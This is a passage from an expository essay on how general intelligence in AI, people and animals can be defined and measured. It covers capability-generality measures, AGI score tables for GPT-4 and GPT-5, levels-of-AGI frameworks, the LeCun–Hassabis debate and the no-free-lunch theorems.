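Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures of capability and generality to people, animals and machines. On letter series like those in the C-test, two programs designed around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people. The programs solved some difficult series of the kind they were designed for but missed easy ones of other kinds. In a maze test taken by 496 people, capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, and about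 13 per cent of the people did worse on the easier mazes. In 140 exercises comparing people with Q-learning, the two had similar capability, but Q-learning was more general.

Generality is also useful to a system with limited resources. If hard tasks take more resources to solve, and all tasks are equally common and equally well rewarded, the system will solve the most tasks by covering the easy ones first. These conditions may not hold. For example, an animal that lives on one difficult food source has good reason to specialise.

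These comparisons depend on how one measures difficulty. In a test of ten rats, difficulty was the number of smells a rat had to remember, up to about 70. Most of the rats did almost equally well at every level, so their generality was low. This result may reflect the scale more than the rats, since the number of smells may not be what makes the task hard for them. The choice of scale can also change a ranking. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sorted iris flowers into species. The most capable program was a neural network by one measure of difficulty and a linear discriminant, a much simpler statistical method, by another.

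### Two robots and five tasks

A hypothetical example shows how the three approaches differ. Two robots work in an office building, and each task below covers one unit on a scale of difficulty.

| Task | Difficulty | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a corridor | 0–1 | Yes | Yes |
| Open a door | 1–2 | Yes | Yes |
| Find an unfamiliar room | 2–3 | Yes | No |
| Plan a round of twelve deliveries | 3–4 | No | Yes |
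| Schedule the building's lifts | 4–5 | No | Yes |

Neither robot is more adaptable by Bennett's rule, because each completes a task that the other does not. If B learned to find an unfamiliar room, it would be more adaptable than A, since it would then do everything A does and more. Comparing the robots by weakness would require more information about their bodies and the rules they have learned.

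Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect the ranking to depend on the weights. If every task counts equally, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.8. If finding the room counts for half and the other tasks for an eighth each, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.5. B's intelligence is stranger, because a person who could schedule lifts could normally find a room, but that does not make B less intelligent than A.

On Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measures, B has more capability and A has more generality:

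| | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 3 | √(2 × 4.5 − 3²) = 0 | 1 |
| Robot B | 4 | √(2 × 10 − 4²) = 2 | 0 |

A solves everything up to difficulty 3, so it is as general as a system can be. B is no more general than a system whose results are unrelated to difficulty.

But suppose a robotics engineer objects that finding an unfamiliar room is the hardest of the five tasks. If we move it to the top of the difficulty scale and shift the two tasks that were above it down one place, B solves the four easiest tasks and has a spread of 0, while A solves the two easiest and the hardest and has a spread of 2. B now leads on both measures, although neither robot has changed. The comparison still depends on a judgement, which is made when setting the scale of difficulty rather than when choosing the weights for a single score.

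### How much stays unranked

Partial orders can leave the most interesting pairs unranked, as the example of the chess program, the rat and the child showed. For Bennett's rule, the problem grows quickly with the number of tasks. Suppose each of two systems has an even chance of completing any task, independently of the others. With five tasks, there is a 41 per cent chance that one system completes everything the other does and more. With 20 tasks, the chance is only 0.6 per cent. If there is no limit on what counts as a task, no system ranks above another, for the same reason that no agent beats another across all computable environments. Anyone using the rule therefore has to choose which tasks to include, though not how to weight them.

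But real abilities are not independent, which weakens the objection. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that if two systems are both perfectly general on the same scale of difficulty, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. Bennett's rule would then rank every such pair, apart from ties. The proportion of unranked pairs therefore depends partly on which systems are compared. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems and found that their profiles were "broadly consistent in shape" but differed in overall level. A single score may lose little in comparisons among such systems, but the finding does not extend to comparisons with people or rats. A partial order also suits comparisons between successive versions of one system, because it shows whether an update has added abilities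 without removing any.

Where a pair remains unranked, Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reply that there is nothing left to discover. A single score would rank the two robots, but only by adding a judgement about how much finding a room matters. Their reply is a good one for someone who wants to know which robot is really more intelligent, but less helpful for someone who has to choose between them.

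A profile of abilities can be more useful than a ranking for predicting whether a system will succeed at a particular task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks by how much they demand on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields, and estimates a system's ability on the same scales. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. Comparing averages would suggest that it will succeed, since its average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

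Zhou and colleagues tested the approach on 15 language models and more than 16,000 questions. A program that used the demand ratings was better than programs that used only the text at predicting whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, especially on unfamiliar types of task. The evidence covers only language models, and the scales draw partly on human psychology, so these profiles are not yet a neutral way to compare all possible minds. But they can help a buyer or manager choose a system for a particular job.

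Some decisions require a single ranking, such as awarding one prize or setting one legal threshold for all systems. Whoever makes such a decision has to choose the weights, and should publish them so that others can check whether different reasonable weights would reverse the result.

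## Measures that take humans as the standard

Employers often want to know whether a machine could do a particular job, and governments often want to know how many jobs machines could soon do. Several groups of researchers therefore measure AI against human abilities. Humans are also the clearest example of broad intelligence that we know, and psychologists have spent more than a century developing tests for them. People can run those tests, whereas nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score or Chollet's exactly.

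AI's effect on the world may also change when it reaches the human level. Benjamin Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that an AI with a narrower range than a person's is a tool that makes people more productive. An AI that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce, and economic growth could speed up enormously. A measure on which a rat can outrank a child does not show how close AI is to that point.

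### The well-educated adult

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 others published *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its abilities. They chose which abilities to test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology.

The theory comes from *factor analysis*, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who do well on one memory test usually do well on other memory tests, but not especially well on vocabulary, the analysis treats memory and vocabulary as separate abilities. The theory has three layers: a general factor like Spearman's at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Since about 2000, almost all major intelligence tests that an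 examiner gives to one person at a time have followed the theory, whether or not their designers say so.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from one version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. They organised the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

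| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information briefly | 2 | 4 |
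| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

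The most striking result is that GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. Most people can easily do the tasks, which include recalling an address someone mentioned earlier in the day and following a formatting rule agreed that week. Both models lost what they had learned when a session ended. Developers can partly make up for this by letting a model consult a very long text while it works, but that is expensive and stops working when a job takes weeks.

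A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. Some of GPT-5's remaining gaps also had more to do with the senses than their labels suggest. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that top models did worse than most people on a well-known test of visual reasoning, but scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same puzzles as text. The models could apparently reason about the patterns but had trouble seeing them.

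The total can hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new can be generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues share this concern, noting that a model could score 90 despite a kind of amnesia, with no memory storage at all. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. If we took that comparison literally and scored each model by its weakest ability, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, and the score would show none of the progress between them.

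A score of 100 is also a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Many graduates would lose points, because a perfect score requires mastery of everything tested, and the sample questions include the aims of the Congress of Vienna, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and a calculus problem.

These scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, because in August 2026 the definition's official website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025 Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, forecast a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. Khoja expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps but thought memory storage needed a breakthrough. Later models made Khoja more confident in the forecast.

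### Levels, percentiles and paid work

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out "Levels of AGI" modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The levels rate a system's performance on each task against that of adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, this means only adults who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance required |
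|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None (a pocket calculator, for example) |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans |

To reach a level of *general* AI, a system has to perform at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system that does so only on a limited set of tasks is *narrow*. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program for playing the board game Go that is narrow but at level 4. Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models of September 2023 at level 1, and in their revised paper of September 2025 they still wrote that no public system had reached level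 2. Nobody can assign the levels precisely, because there is no standard list of tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five degrees.

Shane Legg, who devised universal intelligence with Hutter, co-authored both the levels and a later Google DeepMind framework, published in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

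Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same unpublished tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Each AI system would get a profile showing what percentage of the sample it outperforms on each faculty. As of March 2026 they had no results, and their example profiles are hypothetical. They also found large gaps in the available tests, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

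The same performance can get different ratings under the two frameworks because they use different comparison groups. Suppose one adult in a hundred can write Welsh, and a system writes it better than 30 per cent of those who can. By Morris and colleagues' rule, which compares the system only with adults who can write Welsh, it is below level 2. In a representative sample of all adults, it outperforms the 99 per cent who write no Welsh and another 0.3 per cent who do, which puts it above the 99th percentile. An employer who needs a Welsh translator would want the comparison with people who write Welsh.

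Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample, but most people would fail this test. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Mental abilities tend to go together, so the real proportion is higher, but it could reach half only if the same people were above the median on every faculty. A machine could therefore fail a "human-level" test and still have fewer weaknesses than a typical adult.

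OpenAI's charter defines AGI without listing mental abilities, as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". This definition comes closest to what employers want to know, and it applies however the machine does the work. But Morris and colleagues object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. They add that laws or social attitudes may prevent a system from doing valuable work it is capable of.

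Another difficulty is that the definition depends on prices, which automation can change. In an economy with ten kinds of work, each worth $10 billion a year, machines that outperform people at six kinds lead in 60 per cent of the work by value. If automation then cuts the price of those six kinds by three quarters, they are worth $15 billion out of $55 billion, or 27 per cent. The machines would no longer outperform people at most valuable work, even though their abilities had not declined. Anyone applying the definition would have to fix the prices at some date.

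### Has AI already reached the human level?

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They insist on comparing AI with individual people, who make mistakes and master only a few fields. They also think we should accept the kind of evidence we accept from one another, since we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.

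Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson describes in an article for the university. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which we do not demand of ordinary people. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best language models have passed the first two tiers, and that this is enough to count as general intelligence.

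In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by human tasks but dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. Some of the things people do with their minds, such as controlling their movements, need a body. The objection is fair but easy to answer. Morris and colleagues limit their definition to non-physical tasks, though this means choosing which human abilities count.

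Tim Maudlin argued that intelligent behaviour is not enough to show intelligence. A large enough table of stored answers could handle any typed conversation, and Maudlin thinks nobody would call it intelligent, although Legg and Hutter would. He added that we judge other people by more than their behaviour, since we know they have brains like ours and did not look up the answers. Using that knowledge is not bias. His argument resembles Wang's reason for not trusting IQ tests for machines, and it is a good reason for caution about any test designed for humans. It does not show that today's models resemble the table, which would fail on any question its makers had not foreseen.

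Todd also rejects the conclusion, but for a different reason. In early 2026 he accepted that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks, and argued that it was still worse than almost all humans at others, such as managing a project that lasts more than a few days. He could agree with Chen and colleagues about every test result and still disagree about AGI, because they ask whether a system has as much breadth and depth as we require of an individual person, while he asks whether it still has weaknesses that hardly any person has.

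The disagreement continued in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. Marcus could have used the definition in *A Definition of AGI*, which he co-authored, but according to Forrester he moved the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which looked more like requirements for superintelligence.

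### High scores with little adaptation

Critics often object that language models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply, in a passage quoted on Daily Nous, that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but if they started with the same priors and the slower one needed ten times as much experience, Chollet's formula would rate the faster one up to ten times as intelligent. Human-centred measures mostly test whether a skill is present, so they don't penalise slow learning once it has succeeded.

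These measures give some weight to learning. Morris and colleagues require it for generality, and Burnell and colleagues make it one of their ten faculties. In *A Definition of AGI*, 10 of the 100 points are for memory storage. A separate item called "adaptation" is worth 1 point. It uses a card-sorting test in which the test-taker has to work out the rule after being told only "right" or "wrong", and GPT-5 scored zero on it. The 10 points for speed are for doing simple tasks quickly, not for learning quickly.

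A hypothetical office shows how far the rankings can differ. One worker is a *frozen model*, an AI model whose weights no longer change after training. It knows as much as a well-educated adult but retains nothing from one day to the next. The other worker is a learner that arrives knowing little but remembers almost everything it is taught. Neither has seen the office's own filing rules before.

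| | Frozen model | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Memory storage (out of 10) | 0 | 9 |
| Adaptation item (out of 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Everything else (out of 89) | 89 | 16 |
| **AGI score** | **89** | **26** |
| Files handled correctly in week 1 | 60% | 10% |
| Files handled correctly in week 4 | 60% | 85% |
| Average gain per week | 0 points | 25 points |

The frozen model has more than three times the learner's AGI score, but it ranks last on Wang's rate of learning and, by week 4, is also the worst at the job. It is still the better choice for an employer who needs someone for a single day. The learner would have the higher AGI score only if memory storage and adaptation together made up more than about 47 per cent of the weight, whereas they make up 11 per cent.

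These measures give no credit for abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention that some AI systems can perceive distances by laser, but leave such abilities to later versions of their framework. *A Definition of AGI* also limits the credit for doing human tasks better than humans, so a system that surpassed every mathematician would still get only 10 points for mathematics. The levels of AGI give credit for superhuman performance, but only on tasks that people do.

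None of these measures gives a sensible score for an animal or a group. A dog would get zero for reading and mathematics however fast it learned, and most of the other tests require understanding language. A company could pass nearly every test by sending its best-qualified employee to each one, so its score would reflect its recruitment. Burnell and colleagues face a similar problem with AI systems that use tools. If a model can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory.

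### Who decides which abilities count

Any list of abilities reflects somebody's view of what matters. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Attard-Frost's definition of intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance" that agents, their environments and the people measuring them produce together. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that other weights would be reasonable and that their examples are specific to English and not neutral between cultures.

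The choice of abilities can have odd results even for people. Suppose a deaf professor gets full marks on everything that does not involve sound. Auditory processing is worth 10 points and auditory working memory another 2, so the professor could score as low as 88, one point below the frozen model, which retains nothing from one day to the next. Few people would accept that ranking as a judgement of general intelligence. The test penalises deaf people because its designers counted hearing as part of the mind and left out touch, although they did not design it to rank deaf people.

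Defenders can reply that every definition involves a choice like this. Legg and Hutter's ranking depends on a reference machine, Chollet must choose a range of tasks, and Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally likely. A human-centred list at least makes the choice easy to see. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates *A Definition of AGI* highly for specifying exactly whom it compares machines with, but criticizes it for not specifying whether doing a task only when prompted is enough.

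Nobody can avoid choosing, as the reply says, but some choices have better support than others. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory shows which abilities vary separately among people, but not that the same divisions suit machines. A profile like GPT-5's, with full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, would be extraordinary in a person. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how each faculty affects performance on real tasks. If a low score for learning reliably predicted failure in long jobs, for example, an employer filling such jobs would have a reason to give learning more weight, regardless of how anyone defines intelligence.

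## Whether human intelligence is general

Using people as the standard for general intelligence makes more sense if people are generally intelligent. In December 2025 two of the best-known AI researchers disagreed publicly about whether they are. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025) that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he called human intelligence "actually quite specialized".

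The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly* reports both sides of the dispute. LeCun thinks the generality of human intelligence is an illusion. His main example is chess, which people play badly because they cannot remember enough positions to search through the possible moves. He adds that robots still can't do what any cat can, even though computers mastered calculus decades ago.

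Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he called brains "extremely general", because in theory such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the 747. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

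The two men disagreed about whether human intelligence is general, but they agreed more about the AI of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

### The case for specialisation

In February 2026 Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues set out LeCun's side at length. They distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an educated adult can do many kinds of things, and the other is that people can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They argue that both reasons are circular, because both rely on a definition of generality based on what humans do.

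They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. In their view, people adapt very well to the tasks that mattered in evolution and poorly to many others.

Chess is weak evidence that human intelligence isn't general, because people can learn the game even though they play it at a low level compared with machines. In the terms Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use, this is a limit on capability, and a system with low capability can still be perfectly general. Tasks that people can hardly do are better evidence. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel add detecting electric fields in water and dodging softballs while hovering, although these tasks depend on the body as much as the mind.

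Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by which tasks count and by whether a system must already be able to do them or be able to learn them. This sorts some of the main proposals as follows.

| Which tasks | Can do them | Can learn to do them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Universal intelligence | Hassabis's theoretical sense of "general" |
| Anything important | – | Superhuman adaptable intelligence |
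| Anything humans can do | Parity with an educated adult | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
| Anything important that humans can do | OpenAI's charter | – |

They reject defining general intelligence as the ability to do "anything", because that is infeasible for a system with finite resources. In their view, definitions limited to human tasks, such as Chollet's, are not general. They also object to measuring what a system can already do, because the list of tasks to test would never end.

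Their own proposal is *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has this kind of intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. The measure is how fast the system learns new tasks.

The paper leaves "useful" undefined. It mentions economic value and social agreement as possible standards and treats the choice between them as a separate question, but that choice can decide which system ranks higher. Suppose system A needs 2 days to learn to analyse proteins and 20 to learn to fold laundry, while system B needs 8 days for each. If both tasks count equally, B is faster, with an average of 8 days to A's 11. If protein analysis counts for three quarters of the average, A is faster, with 6.5 days to B's 8.

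Although Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's advice to measure progress against human intelligence, their definition still uses human performance as the level to exceed. Nobody could tell whether a system met it without knowing what people can do and how well.

The definition allows more generality than the paper's title suggests. A system that could learn to beat people at any human task would have a wider range than any person. Under the paper's proposal, it would use that ability to specialize, so one system would fold proteins and another would fold laundry. Each system's acquired skills would be narrow, but its ability to learn would still be very broad, which is close to what Hassabis means by "general".

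Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists on the grounds that resources are finite. If a system divides 1,000 units of energy equally among ten tasks, each gets 100, but among a thousand tasks, each gets only 1. This assumes that work done for one task can't be reused for another. Suppose ten tasks each need 90 units for the same groundwork and 10 units for their own work. Ten specialists would use 1,000 units in total, while one system that did the groundwork once would use 190. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help one another, but warn that tasks can also interfere when they compete for the same parts of a network. The case for specialists therefore depends on how much different tasks have in common.

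### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that has been part of this dispute for years. In a 2017 essay, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes, Chollet wrote that the theorem shows "for a fact" that general intelligence does not exist. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky responded in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

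The theorem has several versions. The one for learning from examples concerns a finite set of cases, each with a true label of yes or no. If every possible labelling is equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of one half on cases it has not seen.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days there are eight possible histories. The table shows how many days three simple methods get right. All three guess "tasty" on the first day.

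| History | Always "tasty" | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| TTN | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TNT | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTN | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| NNT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NNN | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total out of 24** | **12** | **12** | **12** |

The same holds for all 128 possible methods. Each is right every day in one history, wrong every day in another, and makes one mistake in three histories and two in the remaining three.

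Now suppose the cook never switches twice in three days, which rules out TNT and NTN. This small regularity breaks the tie. In the six remaining histories, "same as yesterday" is right on 11 of 18 days, "always tasty" on 9 and "opposite of yesterday" on 7.

The theorem assumes that all histories are equally likely, which makes learning impossible. However many tasty breakfasts someone has eaten, the next one has an even chance of being bad. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore see little significance in all learners doing equally well in such a world, and no good reason to assume that the real world is like that.

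David Wolpert, who proved the early versions of the No Free Lunch theorems, does not claim that all problems are equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he uses equal weighting to show that a learner's success depends on how well it fits the problems it meets. For example, if the cook always switches at least once, so that TTT and NNN are impossible, "opposite of yesterday" scores 11 out of 18 and "same as yesterday" scores 7. Knowing only that real problems are not all equally likely does not tell us which learner fits them.

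Researchers usually choose between learning methods by testing them on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert shows that, averaged over all possible problems, keeping the worst does just as well. No scientist would do that, so scientists evidently assume that the world has some structure, though they find it hard to say exactly what they are assuming.

A weaker result needs no assumption about which problems are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This supports LeCun to the extent that no such learner can be the best at everything, though one could still be very broad. But the result applies equally to rats, people and any future machine, so it cannot show that people are narrow compared with anything else.

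How broad a learner can be depends on how much real problems have in common. A related theorem covers search, where the aim is to find the best of many options. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that for a set of equally likely problems, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the values of the options in any problem always produces another problem in the set. Searching for the highest point in a mountain range does not meet this condition, because neighbouring points usually have similar heights and shuffling the heights would produce a landscape unlike any real one. Igel and Toussaint consider the condition unlikely to hold for problems that matter in practice.

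Experiments also provide evidence of shared structure. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks into images, then gave these to neural networks designed for pictures. The networks fitted the correct labels better than random labels, although the tables looked nothing like natural images. Language models also favoured simple number sequences, even before any training. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real data from very different fields tends to have short descriptions, so a single flexible learner that prefers simplicity can do well in many of them.

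This is good evidence against the idea that every field needs its own kind of learner. However, people chose to collect these datasets, and they may favor data in which they expect a pattern. The experiments also tested networks, so they show that a broad learner is possible without showing that a human is one.

### What unlimited time and memory would allow

Hassabis describes brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a suitably designed one can carry out any computation. His description is plausible in theory, because a patient person with a pencil and endless paper could follow the instructions of any program.

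Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that human intelligence is general. Their main reply to the argument that a person with unlimited memory and time could compute anything is that real people have finite time, memory and attention. These limits do matter, since someone who carried out one step per second would need about 32 years to do what a processor running at a billion steps per second does in one second. But a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory and time could also compute anything. It is as general as a brain in this sense, so this kind of generality can't explain why people learn so many more things than the computer does.

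Hassabis also moves from what a machine can compute to what it can learn, and learning is harder. A machine that can run any program still has to find the right one. The number of candidates doubles with each extra bit of length, from about a thousand at 10 bits to more than 10³⁰ at 100 bits.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar mistake in the other direction. They argue that humans can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions, which is true but proves little. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 cases, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to label those cases yes or no. Almost all of these labellings have no pattern, so learning one means memorising the answer to nearly every case. A person who cannot do this lacks memory, since there is no insight for a better learner to find. Counting all functions equally repeats the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorem. The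 relevant measure is the fraction of problems with a pattern that people can learn, and neither side estimates it.

### Writing, tools and mathematics

Hassabis's remark about inventing chess and aircraft is a better argument, because it concerns what people with ordinary brains have done. Many human limits disappear with the right equipment. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that we cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, but John Machin did it on paper in 1706. Instruments detect electric fields for us. Chess programs beat human players, but people wrote those programs, and computers supply the memory and speed that LeCun says human players lack.

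Individual people may not deserve the credit for inventions like the 747. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, by Crivello, summarises Chollet's 2017 essay as arguing that most human intelligence lies in civilisation, not in the brain. Whether to count a person's notebook, computer and colleagues as part of the system being ranked is a separate question, but the answer has to be the same for everyone. For example, a ranking that makes Carlsen play chess without a computer should also make the inventors of the 747 work without a library.

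Tools also extend people's range unevenly. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* accepts that people with computers, or in organisations, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, but notes that these combinations have their own blind spots. It suggests that generalising may be very hard. A tool usually helps only once somebody understands a problem well enough to build or use the tool. A mathematician can write a program that packs four-dimensional shapes without getting any better at picturing them. This counts as success if the aim is to solve the problem, but not if the aim is for the person to learn to solve it unaided.

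The same dependence limits LeCun's claim that we can't see our blind spots. People learned from chess programs how badly they play, and from instruments that there are colours and sounds nobody can perceive. People may well have other blind spots that nobody has thought to look for, but unknown failures are hard to use as evidence of how narrow people are.

### More general than a chimpanzee

Yudkowsky avoids most of these difficulties by treating generality as a comparison. In his LessWrong entry *General intelligence*, he describes humans as general in the sense that their thinking applies far more widely than that of chimpanzees. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

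An intelligence can be general in this sense and still be bad at some tasks. Yudkowsky accepts that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the easier problem. He also gives the example of reversing a hash function, which turns a string of text into a scrambled code. The code is easy to compute but, if the function is secure, practically impossible to reverse. Someone who chose a long random string can write a one-line program that "solves" its code by printing the string, while the most intelligent system in the universe might fail. That failure would not be evidence that the system was less general.

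General intelligence in this sense is also different from human-level performance. Yudkowsky thinks a mind could be weaker overall than a human's and still far more general than a chimpanzee's, because people have many specialised abilities, such as throwing stones, that general intelligence may not need.

A comparison still requires some way to count abilities. Chimpanzees do some things better than people, so Bennett's rule would leave the two species unranked. *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that if one person is better at one thing and another is better at two thousand, it is silly to insist that they are level. The second person would rank higher under most weightings that anyone would defend, though not if the one skill counted for more than the two thousand together.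 Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* makes a similar point about strength. We can say that Mike Tyson is stronger than the author's grandmother without a theory of pure strength, because he would beat her at one kind of lifting after another.

LeCun could accept all of this but might dispute Yudkowsky's explanation. Yudkowsky argues that people have no instincts for shipbuilding or metalwork, yet are better than chimpanzees at both, so the two crafts must share some underlying mental work. An ancient Greek would have seen only the differences between ships and anvils, without knowing that both crafts use the same parts of the brain to plan and to correct movements. Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate such overlaps for the same reason.

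The psychologist Howard Gardner, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, holds instead that people are predisposed to more specific mental operations. Or people may mainly be better at copying one another, so that each generation starts with more skills than any individual could invent. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is large enough to show that human abilities are unusually broad, but it fits all three explanations.

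### Evidence that could separate the sides

LeCun and Hassabis should disagree about how quickly learning gets harder as problems become less like the ones people evolved to solve. They agree about chess results, so more of those would not help. People get much worse at packing shapes when the number of dimensions rises from two to four, which favours LeCun, although part of the drop comes from the larger number of possible arrangements. A better experiment would present the same abstract problem in several forms, some with familiar objects and others with only unfamiliar symbols, and give people weeks to practise with pencil and paper. If they eventually learned nearly all the forms, Hassabis's claim would hold for real brains as well as ideal ones, but LeCun would have the better case if practice hardly helped with the unfamiliar forms.

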